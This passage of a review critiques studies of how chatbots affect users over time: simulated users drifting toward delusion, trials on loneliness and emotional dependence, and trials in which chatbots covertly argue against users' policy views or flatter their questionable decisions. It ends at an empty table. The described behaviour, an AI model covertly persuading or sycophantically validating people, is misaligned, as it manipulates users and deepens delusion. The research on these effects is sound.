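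The chatbot's own earlier replies may matter more. In conversations involving a delusion, longer runs of replies that accepted the user's premises were associated with fewer attempts to direct the user to help (a correlation of −0.44). In conversations involving distress but no delusion, they were associated with slightly more (+0.26). Aquilina and colleagues suggest that every unchallenged premise adds to a "narrative debt" that makes it harder for the chatbot to object later. This would be a clear case of a drifting model, but the correlation could also arise because models that tend to accept premises also tend not to intervene.

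### Simulated users who are free to drift

In that study, the schedule determined how the user changed, whereas *AI Psychosis* (Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues, 2026) let its simulated users change freely and measured the result. The researchers started with 1,166 Reddit users who had each posted at least 100 times in forums about experiences such as paranoia, hearing voices and depersonalization (a feeling of detachment from oneself). They statistically matched these users with people from forums on subjects like cooking and engineering, so that the two groups were similar in activity and writing.

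The researchers created each simulated user by giving GPT-5-nano five of a person's posts and telling it to reply in the same style. Each simulated user then exchanged messages for 34 turns with GPT-5 or with a small Llama or Qwen model.

The researchers scored every turn with their DelusionScore, a classifier's estimate of the probability, from 0 to 1, that a text is delusion-related. They built the classifier from 1,500 posts in the delusion-related forums and 1,500 from other forums, setting aside a quarter of the posts for testing. It uses the same kind of formula as the simple detector for chatbot replies.

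DelusionScore rose by 0.018 to 0.021 per turn for simulated users based on the delusion-related forums, depending on the chatbot, and fell by 0.012 to 0.014 per turn for the comparison group. Doubts about whether the world is real had the steepest rise of any theme, or tied for it, with all three chatbots. With GPT-5, the delusion-related group had an average score of 0.75 and a slope of 0.021, so a straight line over 34 turns would end at about 1.10, above the maximum score. If the slope covers the whole conversation, the rise must have slowed before the end.

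Shimgekar and colleagues then repeated the conversations with the simulated user's latest DelusionScore added to the chatbot's prompt at every turn. The slopes became negative (−0.019 for GPT-5 and Llama, −0.017 for Qwen). The chatbots had tended to elaborate on the user's ideas, with remarks such as "some philosophers have proposed simulation theories", but with the score in the prompt they were more cautious and steered the user towards neutral explanations or support.

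The study's most informative comparison is the one that kept the personas the same and changed only the chatbot's prompt. The study's main comparison is between two kinds of simulated user who both talked to a chatbot, so it can't show how either would have developed without one. A language model told to imitate five posts about paranoia might produce increasingly paranoid text whoever it is talking to.

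The measure also has problems. The classifier learned to tell forums apart, and when two annotators read 100 of the posts, their labels matched the forum labels on only 80. Posts about depersonalization count as delusion-related, although depersonalization is not in itself a delusion. If a conversation moves from feelings of unreality to cooking, the score will probably fall even if the person's beliefs have not changed. Shimgekar and colleagues acknowledge that the score may partly reflect the topic and does not measure how strongly anyone holds a belief.

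Using such a score in a real product would also require a detector that works on real users. Aquilina and colleagues had four open-weight models check for delusions before replying. Combined with guidance on how to respond, this made the models confirm delusions less, but they were often wrong about who was deluded. OLMo missed 80% of the turns that contained a delusion, and Llama 3.1 8B wrongly flagged 62% of the turns that contained only distress.

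### Tests that span many sessions

Both of these studies stay within one conversation. For *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) assembled 2,400 conversation histories of 10 to 50 sessions each, with imaginary gaps of at least a day between sessions. People wrote 40% of the histories and a language model wrote the rest. The topics are health, politics, personal values and products. Annotators rated the user's beliefs after every session on scales from −1 to 1. In some sessions the user encounters new evidence, in some the user contradicts an earlier statement, and in others the conversation pushes towards a different view without evidence.

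Seven models, all now old, read the transcripts and predicted what the user believed. When they also received the five most relevant earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 out of 1 for tracking changes in belief that resulted from evidence, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.74. Access to earlier sessions raised this score by 0.09 on average.

The histories are already complete when a model reads them, so the model has no opportunity to influence the user. BeliefShift can test whether a model keeps track of a person whose views are changing, a skill that would be useful in a user-level monitor. It can't test whether the model changes anyone's views. Myakala and colleagues nevertheless conclude that models nudge users away from their earlier beliefs, based on a measure called the Drift Coherence Score. They calculate it from the sessions that contain pressure but no new evidence:

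drift score = 1 − average of [(p · u) / (|p||u| + ε)]

Here p is the change in the model's estimate of the user's beliefs since the previous session, u is the change the annotators recorded, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The fraction is near 1 when p and u point in the same direction. A drift score near 1 is supposed to be good and a score near 0 bad.

If the user's beliefs did not move at all, u and the fraction are both zero, and the model gets a perfect score no matter how much its own estimate moved. But if the user's beliefs moved a little and the model followed them exactly, the fraction is about 1 and the score is about 0. A model can therefore score higher by being wrong about real changes, so the published scores of 0.57 to 0.81 are not good evidence about drift in the models or in the users.

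*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) describes a simulation that covers a longer period and has more characters. Simulated students quarrel, make up and consult a chatbot for 15 or 50 days, while the program tracks their stress, self-reliance and dependence on AI. Unlike the other simulations, it includes a version without AI for comparison. But rules control how the students treat each other, and a language model evaluates each consultation, so those rules and evaluations determine how fast the simulated dependence grows.

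### Does a simulated user change as a person would?

Shimgekar and colleagues checked their simulated users against real people. On a measure of word use, the simulated text correlated at 0.75 to 0.80 with posts by the person it imitated and at 0.61 to 0.70 with posts by someone else. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) proposes broader checks, including whether simulated users express emotions and reveal personal details as real users do. But a simulated user could pass all these checks and still change its mind far too easily.

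Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, tested whether language models can simulate how people's views change. They asked 391 people in the UK for their views on a universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs. The participants read three Reddit comments on each topic and then gave their views again, which produced 1,173 before-and-after pairs. Six language models simulated each participant individually. Each model received the person's demographic details, personality traits, familiarity with the topic and original view, and the same comments.

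The models' predictions of a person's final view were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 points on a five-point scale. Five of the six models showed no statistically significant bias in either direction, so their average predictions looked reasonable even though many individual predictions were wrong. When the models also had to guess people's original views, all six failed. Details such as age and personality, which researchers often use to build personas, made no consistent difference to accuracy.

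The five models' average errors were between 0.01 and 0.07 points. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, eight weeks of covert persuasion moved real people by 0.05 points, so a simulation could easily miss an effect of that size or show one that doesn't exist. Comparing two chatbots with the same simulated users would cancel some of this error if it is similar for both chatbots.

The models' views also changed much more often than people's did, but usually by a smaller amount. Most of the models placed too many people in the middle of the scale. The correlation between the models' rankings of which comments people would find convincing and the participants' own rankings was close to zero.

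A simulated user whose beliefs shift slightly after every conversation can mislead a study of belief drift. A real person's beliefs might stay the same through nineteen conversations and move two points after the twentieth. In that case, a test with the simulated user would find a gradual drift over twenty sessions that doesn't occur in people, and would miss the sudden change.

Errors can also compound in a simulation with many rounds, because each round starts from the view at the end of the previous one, and Pohl and colleagues found that the models need accurate starting points. They call this risk "simulation drift". Their experiment covered a single step, so it does not establish how quickly the errors would grow. The participants also read comments rather than talking to a chatbot, and gave ordinary opinions on ordinary subjects. Simulating months of conversation with someone who is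 losing touch with reality is probably harder, but the study did not test this.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same practical tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote too much alike and lacked realistic frustration, and the AI agents succeeded more often with them than with people. In a test for delusions, excessive cooperation could distort the result in either direction. A simulated user may accept a chatbot's flattery more readily than a person would, but it may also accept sensible advice that a deluded person would reject. Such compliance could explain some of the improvement that Shimgekar and colleagues found when they gave chatbots the DelusionScore.

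Developers can test a chatbot on real conversations instead of inventing a user. Moore and colleagues did this in *DelusionEval*, and note that none of the earlier delusion tests they reviewed used real conversations between users and chatbots. Because the user's messages are fixed, a replay can measure how a new chatbot would reply to a deluded person, but not whether a better reply would have helped.

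## Randomised trials of loneliness and dependence

Researchers test whether a better chatbot leaves people better off by randomly giving them different chatbots, or none, and comparing how they are doing some weeks later. Four such trials, each lasting three or four weeks, measured outcomes including loneliness, attachment or social life. One found that people who talked to a chatbot became lonelier than those who carried on as usual, while the other three found no overall effect on loneliness. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the trials differ greatly in size and compare different things.

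### Comparing one chatbot with another

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, each pairing a mode (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with a kind of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). The trial was a joint project of MIT and OpenAI, which also published a separate analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use.

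*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) lists the four outcomes the team chose in advance: loneliness, socialising with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use. Participants rated their loneliness from 1 to 4 and their dependence from 1 to 5. They earned $100 for finishing the study. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day with the chatbot, and even the heaviest user averaged less than 28 minutes.

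After four weeks, neither the mode nor the kind of conversation had a significant effect on any of the four outcomes. Participants were slightly less lonely on average than at the start, but every condition included a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether the chatbot caused the drop. People may join a study when they are feeling lonely and feel better a month later even without a chatbot.

In the trial, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever condition they were in. But the researchers assigned only a daily minimum of use, so a third factor, such as a breakup in the second week, could explain both the heavier use and the worse outcomes.

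Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps but doesn't remove the problem. The adjustment can't account for later events, such as a breakup in the second week, and the starting score is an imperfect measure of loneliness. Even if the chatbot had no effect, the adjusted analysis would show about 0.04 SD more loneliness for every SD of extra use, assuming that use has a correlation of 0.2 with true loneliness and that a fifth of the variation in starting scores is random error.

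The paper's abstract changed between versions. The first, from March 2025, reported that voice chatbots seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, that this advantage shrank at high levels of use, and that personal conversations slightly increased loneliness. The revised abstract, from October 2025, reports no significant effects of condition and emphasises the link with voluntary use more.

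The revision is more reliable. Comparing two of the modes and two of the conversation types with a reference group on four outcomes takes 16 tests. Even if mode and topic made no difference, 16 independent tests would produce at least one significant result 56% of the time. Comparing heavy users of voice with heavy users of text also partly undoes the randomisation, because voice and text may attract different people to heavy use.

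### An adjustable dose of friendliness

Kirk and colleagues also compared chatbots with each other, but they varied a single trait in small steps. As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers trained one more list, a steering vector, on pairs of replies in which one reply sought a relationship with the user and the other avoided it. Adding the vector to the activations made the first kind of reply more likely, and subtracting it made the second kind more likely. They applied it at one layer of Llama 3.1 70B:

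new activations = h + λ·v

Here h is the original list of activations, v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. At −1 the chatbot was cold and formal, and at 1 it expressed emotions, claimed to have had experiences and showed an interest in the relationship. In a preliminary study with 297 people, ratings of these qualities rose steadily with the dose.

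The steering vector also raised the model's score on a test of sycophancy, from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at 1.5. Participants who received a friendlier chatbot therefore probably received a more flattering one too, and the trial can't show how much of any effect came from friendliness and how much from flattery.

In the main trial, Kirk and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomised the dose, the topic (participants' emotional lives or UK policy), and whether the chatbot had a memory of earlier sessions. A second study gave 1,506 other people from the same recruitment pool a single session and surveyed them again about a month later. Both studies randomised the dose, but people were not randomly assigned to one study or the other.

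The trial tested whether liking and wanting diverge over time, as they do in Kirk and colleagues' account of dependence. It measured liking by asking participants after every session how likeable and engaging the chatbot was. It measured wanting by asking them once a week how strongly they agreed with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week".

Participants initially rated the relationship-seeking chatbots as more engaging, but the gap narrowed over time. Engagingness ratings fell by 0.17 points per session on a 100-point scale for the relationship-seeking versions and rose by 0.19 for the relationship-avoiding ones. Separation distress was 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions and increased faster. Participants' sense of being understood by the chatbot fell by 1.7 points a week, whereas it rose in the three-week sycophancy trial.

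This fits the account, except that separation distress may have risen in the final week only because the statement's meaning changed. On the first three Fridays, "finished this week" meant a break until Monday, but on the fourth it meant the conversations were over for good.

Comparing conversation topics gives better evidence of an effect that builds up over time. After one week, participants who discussed their emotional lives were 4 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts with the chatbot than those who discussed policy. After four weeks, they were 9 points more comfortable. The gap in reliance, which covers wanting to discuss problems with the chatbot and acting on what it said, grew from 7 points to 10. Policy debates give people little reason to confide, which explains why there would be some gap but not why the gaps widened.

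Engagement and attachment both peaked at a friendliness dose of 0.5 and were lower at 1. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 models on the same scale, and the median model released in 2025 scored 0.28, so making such a model somewhat friendlier would move it towards the peak.

### Saying goodbye, and beliefs about consciousness

Asking people about attachment may encourage them to report it, so Kirk and colleagues also tested behavior. At the end of the trial, they told participants that the servers would shut down, then let them either say goodbye to their chatbot or leave immediately. Pay was the same either way, so saying goodbye took extra time for no extra money. Of those who reached the end, 44% said goodbye, and they reported far more separation distress than those who left immediately (65.6 points compared with 35.9).

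After a single session, the odds of saying goodbye were about half as high, which implies a rate of around 28%. Dropout could explain some of the difference, because bored participants may have left the month-long trial early. But even if everyone who dropped out would have skipped the goodbye, the month-long trial's rate would still be about 40%.

The test is less informative about what makes people attached. People were not significantly more likely to say goodbye to the relationship-seeking versions than to the relationship-avoiding ones, because many also said goodbye to the coldest version. They may do so out of affection, politeness or curiosity. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about the chatbot afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

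The trial also changed some people's ideas about AI in general. After four weeks, participants who had used a relationship-seeking version scored 4.9 points higher on a 100-point scale measuring belief that AI systems are really conscious and have feelings, although most still thought they are not. In the single-session study, the difference was 0.9 points and not statistically significant. Judging by the published p-values, the 4-point gap between the studies is probably real.

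Kirk and colleagues conclude that repeated interactions are needed to change beliefs about AI in general. However, participants in the month-long study answered at the end of their last session, while those in the single-session study answered about a month after their only one. A single session may have changed beliefs for a few days without being detected, because nobody was surveyed during that time. Surveying both groups one month after their last session would separate the effect of the number of sessions from that of the time since the last one.

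This attachment had no measurable effect on well-being. The relationship-seeking versions put people in a slightly better mood just after a session, but after four weeks the difference in emotional health was 0.00 SD (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05). Social health, which includes loneliness, differed by 0.04 SD, which was also not significant. People who had talked about their emotional lives ended with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 SD, than those who had talked about policy.

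### What the "dependency" profile measures

Kirk and colleagues also looked for a minority who become dependent. They fitted one line to each person's liking ratings over the month and another to their wanting ratings, then grouped people by whether each line went up or down.

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% ("dependency") | 18.1% |

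Chance alone could explain why almost a quarter of people appeared to begin developing a dependency within a month. The method places every participant in one of four categories and counts a tiny slope the same as a steep one. If nobody had changed and the ratings had only varied at random, each line would be equally likely to go up or down, and 25% of people would land in the dependency category.

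Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and wanting rose for 68.2%. Given these overall trends, 28% of participants (0.411 × 0.682) would have had both changes if the two were independent. The actual figure is lower, at 23%, because liking and wanting tended to move in the same direction. The 23% figure alone is therefore not evidence that liking and wanting decoupled in any particular group of people, and most participants with both changes may have had nothing wrong with them.

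The difference between the groups is better evidence. Random variation in the ratings puts some people in the dependency category whichever chatbot they use, but randomisation makes this about equally common in every group, so subtracting one group's share from the other's removes most of it. Kirk and colleagues estimate one extra case for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, a difference of 4.3 percentage points (roughly 25% compared with 21%). They estimate one extra case for every 11 people who used a relationship-seeking version and discussed their emotional lives, compared with people who discussed policy with a relationship-avoiding version.

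The first of these estimates is very uncertain. Its p-value of 0.025 comes from a one-sided test for an increase. The two-sided 95% interval runs from about zero to almost 9 percentage points, so the data are compatible with anything from no extra cases to one for every 11 or 12 people. The evidence for the combination was stronger, with a p-value of 0.002.

Even if the difference is real, it may not reflect dependence. Over the month, people came to like the cold chatbots more and the friendly ones slightly less, so liking should have fallen for more people in the friendly group. Wanting scores rose for about two-thirds of participants. If changes in wanting and liking were unrelated, a gap of six or seven percentage points in the share of people whose liking fell would produce the whole 4.3-point difference without any dependence. A stricter test could count only people whose slopes were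 larger than their margins of error, and check whether those people also had trouble stopping.

### Comparing a chatbot with something else

Trials that give everyone a chatbot can't show the effect of using one. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) included a group without one. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with the companion Replika or play text-based word games, for at least ten minutes a day over 21 days. Word games are a sensible comparison because both groups have a daily on-screen text task, but only one has a companion.

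On days 1, 7, 14 and 21, participants completed surveys that included a 20-question loneliness scale and an 18-question social health scale. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on their social health or relationships.

Guingrich and Graziano then compared people within the chatbot group. Those who had a stronger desire for company at the start tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported a greater effect on their social lives. The researchers propose that this is how chatbots affect human relationships. The evidence for this is much weaker than the randomised comparison, because the study did not randomise how humanlike people found the chatbot. Enjoying Replika could lead someone both to see it as more humanlike and to credit it with more influence.

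A high score on the measure of influence does not by itself indicate harm, because the measure combines good and bad effects. Participants rated the chatbot's effect on their relationships from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral, and the researchers used the distance from 4 as the size of the effect. A person who answered 6 because the chatbot helped and a person who answered 2 because it did harm would both score 2.

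Fréget and colleagues ran by far the largest of the four trials. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that it included 12,365 French adults, half of them assigned to have a personal conversation with an AI every day for 28 days, using any chatbot they liked. The other half continued their usual AI use and noted the days on which they discussed personal matters with an AI, according to the trial's registration, *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (2026).

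In their analysis plan, Fréget and colleagues described possible mechanisms for either result. Talking through a worry might give people support and make them readier to see friends, or it might keep them focused on the worry and take the place of seeing friends. The results matched the second mechanism. They found that loneliness and depressed feelings increased in the treatment group compared with the control group, and that life satisfaction fell. Osmonbekov reports that participants also spent less time with friends and family, even though they rated the conversations as pleasant.

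The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and with this many participants even a very small effect can be statistically significant. The analysis compares everyone assigned to the conversations with everyone in the control group, whether or not they followed the instructions. This keeps the two groups comparable but makes the measured effect smaller when some people don't follow them. If only half of the treatment group changed their habits, and loneliness rose by 0.10 SD in that half alone, the trial would report a rise of 0.05 SD.

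The researchers surveyed people only at the beginning and end of the trial, so they can't tell whether loneliness rose in the first few days or built up over the month. They also never saw the conversations, so they can't check Fréget's suggestion to Osmonbekov that a chatbot may sometimes "reinforce grievances or prolong rumination".

### How small an effect could each trial detect?

A trial can easily miss a small effect. Suppose two groups have n people each, and the researchers measure the outcome in SD units. Even if the treatment does nothing, the difference between the two averages will vary from trial to trial, with a standard error of √(2/n).

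By convention, a difference counts as significant when it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly 1.96 standard errors would pass this test only half the time, because chance pushes the result below the line as often as above it. For a trial to detect the effect 80% of the time, which is what researchers mean by 80% power, the effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two gives 2.8:

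smallest detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × √(2/n)

The table applies this to the main comparison in each trial. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, n is 327, the number of people who used each mode. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, n is roughly 800, the number of people who used either of the two relationship-seeking doses.

| Trial | Comparison | People per group | Smallest detectable effect | Effect on loneliness |
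|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 91 | 0.41 SD | Not significant |
| Fang and colleagues | One ChatGPT mode or another | 327 | 0.22 SD | Not significant |
| Kirk and colleagues | Relationship-seeking or relationship-avoiding | 800 | 0.14 SD | Not significant (part of social health) |
| Fréget and colleagues | Daily personal conversations or usual habits | 6,180 | 0.05 SD | Increased |

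Comparisons between single cells of the nine-condition trial are much less sensitive. With 109 people in each cell, the smallest detectable effect is 0.38 SD. The last row assumes that all 12,365 people answered the final survey. If a fifth of them dropped out, the rate assumed in the plan, the smallest detectable effect would be 0.06 SD.

These numbers somewhat overstate the smallest detectable effects, because the formula uses only final scores. Adjusting for each person's starting score removes the variation in final scores that starting scores predict, which multiplies the smallest detectable effect by √(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between starting and final scores. If r is 0.8, the multiplier is 0.6, and the figure for Fang and colleagues falls from 0.22 to 0.13 SD. Kirk and colleagues made this adjustment, and their confidence interval for emotional health implies that they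 could have detected an effect of about 0.07 SD, half the value in the table.

Even so, small trials have little chance of finding small effects. Suppose a month of chatbot use increases loneliness by 0.05 SD, and trials compare only final scores. A trial with 6,180 people per group would detect this effect about 80% of the time, one with 327 per group about 10%, and one with 91 per group about 6%, which is barely above the 5% false-positive rate. The null result from Guingrich and Graziano is therefore good evidence against a large effect on loneliness, but almost no evidence about an effect as small as Fréget and colleagues could detect.

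### Why the results seem to disagree

Sample size explains only part of the disagreement. Fang et al. and Kirk et al. compared chatbots with other chatbots, so if every version made people equally lonely, the difference between groups would be zero however many people took part. Their results are therefore compatible with chatbots in general being harmful, harmless or helpful.

Kirk and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the closest comparison is with people who had only one session. Participants who discussed policy for a month ended with emotional health 0.09 SD better than that group, and those who discussed their emotional lives ended at about the same level. This seems to contradict the French trial, but people in the two studies may have differed from the start. The published interval for the 0.09 figure runs from 0.08 to 0.25, which puts the estimate unusually close to the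 lower end, so one of those numbers is probably a misprint.

The French trial has a different weakness. Its control group had no daily task, so the treatment combined talking to an AI with spending time every day on one's own experiences, feelings and concerns. Either might make people lonelier. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would separate the two effects.

A smaller trial, described in UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness*, did include a diary. For two weeks, 296 first-semester university students texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend" or wrote one sentence a day in a diary. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the diary. Writing one sentence is a very light task, but the result suggests that a supportive chatbot may do little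 more for lonely people than any small daily exercise.

The trial by Kirk and colleagues provides similar evidence. One group discussed emotions and another discussed policy, with the same chatbots and for the same amount of time, and emotional health was slightly worse in the emotions group. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic, but a difference of 0.06 SD would have been far too small for them to detect. So the harm in the French trial, if it is similar, may come partly from dwelling on personal problems every day. This is still a guess, because no trial has compared personal conversations with an AI, an equally long personal diary and no task.

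It also matters when researchers measure loneliness, because a pleasant conversation can bring some relief and still leave the person no better off a month later. In a week-long study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024), loneliness was lower after using the chatbot on four of the seven days. But it also fell over the week in the comparison group, so a before-and-after study of the chatbot users alone would have exaggerated the benefit. UBC News (2026) reports that the chatbot in the student trial reduced negative mood, but that students were no less lonely after two weeks of using it.

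Zhao and colleagues tested a different treatment by having ChatGPT users give up AI assistants for two weeks. Their loneliness fell slightly compared with that of a group that stopped for one day (β = −0.10), even though 84.4% of participants mostly used AI for productivity rather than company. Some described asking other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to AI. If that is why loneliness fell, a trial that varies only how friendly a chatbot is would miss the effect, because participants could ask any version for help instead of asking a colleague.

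### Dropouts and people who know they are in a study

Dropout can make randomised groups differ by the end of a trial. If people who disliked the daily conversations stopped answering, the remaining treatment group would look happier than the original one. In the main trial by Kirk and colleagues, 91.2% of participants who had at least one session reached the final one, and dropout did not differ between conditions. Fréget and colleagues expected to lose 20% of participants, but in a pilot with 1,000 people, dropout was unrelated to which group people were assigned to.

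Fréget and colleagues also planned to calculate Lee bounds, which show how much uneven dropout could change the estimated effect. Suppose that 80% of the control group and 78% of the treatment group answer the final survey. The extra 2 points are one-fortieth of the control group's respondents. The researchers calculate the effect twice, once without the loneliest fortieth of control respondents and once without the least lonely fortieth. The true effect for people who would have answered whichever group they were assigned to should lie between the two results, sampling error aside.

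If scores are normally distributed, each removal shifts the control group's average by 0.06 SD, about as much as the smallest effect the trial could detect. An imbalance of only two percentage points could therefore put a small effect in doubt. Recruiting more people would not help, because this kind of dropout biases the average by the same amount in a trial of any size.

Awareness of being studied is harder to measure. Participants in the French trial knew whether they had been told to talk to an AI, and by 2026 many would have heard that chatbots make people lonely, so some may have answered accordingly. This is a bigger problem for reports of feelings than for counts of dinners eaten alone, though both are self-reported. It is less of a problem in trials that compare chatbots, because everyone talks to one and a participant with a slightly friendly version has little reason to guess what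 the others received.

Being in a study also changes how people use the chatbot. Most participants in these trials talked to it for five or ten minutes a day because researchers paid them to. Someone who stops using it when the payments end has shown no emotional dependence. Researchers can't ethically assign a person to use a companion for six hours a night, so these trials can provide little evidence about very heavy use.

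The trials also include few of the people most likely to be harmed. Only 4% of the participants recruited by Kirk and colleagues already used AI daily for companionship or emotional support, about 80 people, or 16 at each dose. Severe harm would probably be even rarer than such use. If one user in a thousand developed a serious delusion during a month of use, there would be a 67% chance that nobody in a group of 400 did.

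## Randomised trials of changing beliefs and attitudes

Researchers who study belief drift can choose a belief in advance, have a chatbot argue against it, and measure whether it changes. Most such experiments last a single conversation, but two recent trials lasted longer. In one, a chatbot covertly argued about a single policy for eight weeks. In the other, people discussed personal decisions for three weeks with chatbots that either affirmed their views or did not.

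### Eight weeks of covert argument

Velez and colleagues built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and file uploads, so that people could use it instead of ChatGPT or Claude. They emailed almost five million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. For four weeks, participants did paid tasks such as planning trips, which gave them time to get used to the service. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

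The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For 1,422 of them, the chatbot covertly argued against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. Its instructions allowed one or two sentences on the subject per conversation, and only when the user had brought up something related, such as jobs, taxes or poverty. Another 1,106 people used the same chatbot without these instructions. The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end of the study they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

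The choice of basic income favored the persuader, because few Americans have firm views on it and it fits naturally into conversations about work and money. Even so, eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by only 0.034 SD (95% confidence interval 0 to 0.069). The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 SD. On a question about paying every adult $1,500 a month, these effects correspond to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support.

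The weekly surveys repeated one question about basic income. The effect was not significant in any of the seven surveys during the treatment, and the estimates ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD with no clear upward trend.

### How much of the argument reached people

Velez and colleagues expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the subject of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every participant's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once.

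The chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. When it was supposed to oppose the policy, it often began by acknowledging the benefits. Only 44% of the covert group had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side, and the average was 1.2 such conversations per person in eight weeks.

The 0.034 SD figure is the effect of assignment. As in the French loneliness trial, counting everyone keeps the groups comparable but dilutes the effect, here with the many people whose chatbot never raised the subject. Researchers can instead estimate the effect on the people reached by dividing by the difference that assignment made to the share who heard the argument, which was 51 percentage points among those who answered the final survey:

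effect on people reached = effect of assignment / rise in share reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The calculation assumes that the covert instructions had no effect on people who never heard the argument. The result is about twice the effect of assignment but only a fifth of the effect of the open conversation, so low exposure explains only part of the gap. The covert arguments were also shorter. In a typical covert conversation, sentences mentioning basic income totalled 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

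The right figure depends on the question. A regulator who wants to know what would happen if a company secretly gave its chatbot such instructions needs the effect of assignment, because the subject would also come up rarely in real use. Someone who wants to know whether hearing an argument repeatedly changes people's minds needs the effect on people who heard it repeatedly, and few people in this trial did.

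### Does repeated persuasion add up?

The flat weekly results could mean that the effects of repeated persuasion do not accumulate, or that the chatbot delivered too little persuasion to show whether they do. The second explanation is more likely, given the trial's data.

If the effect had grown steadily from zero to 0.034 SD over the eight weeks, each week would have added about 0.004 SD. The weekly estimates, with standard errors of 0.017 to 0.020 SD, were far too imprecise to detect growth that slow. Much of the exposure also came in the last three weeks, so there was little reason to expect an effect before then.

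Velez and colleagues also found that the effect on opinions was no larger among people predicted to give the chatbot more openings for persuasion. They made these predictions by replaying each participant's conversations from before the treatment. In the covert group, the third of people with the most predicted openings went on to have an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the third with the fewest.

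This is weak evidence against accumulation, because the difference in exposure was only about one conversation. If 1.2 conversations produced 0.034 SD, one more would add about 0.03 SD. The standard error for a difference between two groups, each a third of the sample, is roughly 0.045 SD, so the trial would probably have missed an effect that small.

There is better evidence that the effects fade. About a quarter of the people who answered the final survey had had a conversation in the previous 24 hours that gave an opening to bring up basic income. The effect of assignment was 0.099 SD among them, which implies an effect of only about 0.01 SD among everyone else. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the researchers ran the analysis after seeing the results and people who often talk about money may be unusual in other ways.

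A side experiment during the first four weeks supports the same conclusion. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, and randomly assigned it either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided version moved opinions by 0.17 SD compared with the balanced one. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by nine weeks it was 0.03 SD and no longer statistically significant. The chatbot could change people's minds when they discussed the topic with it, and some of the change lasted for weeks without further argument.

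A simple model shows how fading limits accumulation. Suppose a person hears an argument once a week. Each time, their opinion moves by m, and a share r of any earlier movement survives each week. Just after the nth exposure, the total movement is:

total = m × (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

A fall from 0.17 to 0.10 SD in three weeks implies that r is about 0.84. Eight weekly exposures would then move the person by 4.7m, and the total could never exceed about 6.3m however long the weekly exposures continued. If the person heard the argument only once every eight weeks, which is about how often the average person in the covert group heard it, the limit would be 1.3m, because most of each effect would be gone before the next exposure.

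In the model, every exposure is equally effective, but real people might become bored or suspicious. Participants in the covert group were 0.13 SD more likely than the control group to say that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it after the study, though they used it about as much as the control group did during the trial.

The trial is therefore good evidence that occasional covert remarks about a policy have little effect on average, but weak evidence about what eight weeks of frequent persuasion would do.

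### Three weeks of affirmation

The three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues did not have this problem, because the researchers assigned the conversations. Participants in the chatbot groups had twelve conversations about personal matters, four a week. The researchers wrote topics about questionable decisions, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, where uncritical support could do the most damage.

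The trial compared a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, and a challenging one that pointed out flaws in the user's reasoning. All three used GPT-4o, and a second pass removed any validating language left in the neutral chatbot's replies. A fourth group had no chatbot and answered surveys only at the beginning and end.

The table compares the sycophantic chatbot with the neutral one. The point differences are on seven-point scales.

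| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Pattern over the three weeks |
|---|---|---|
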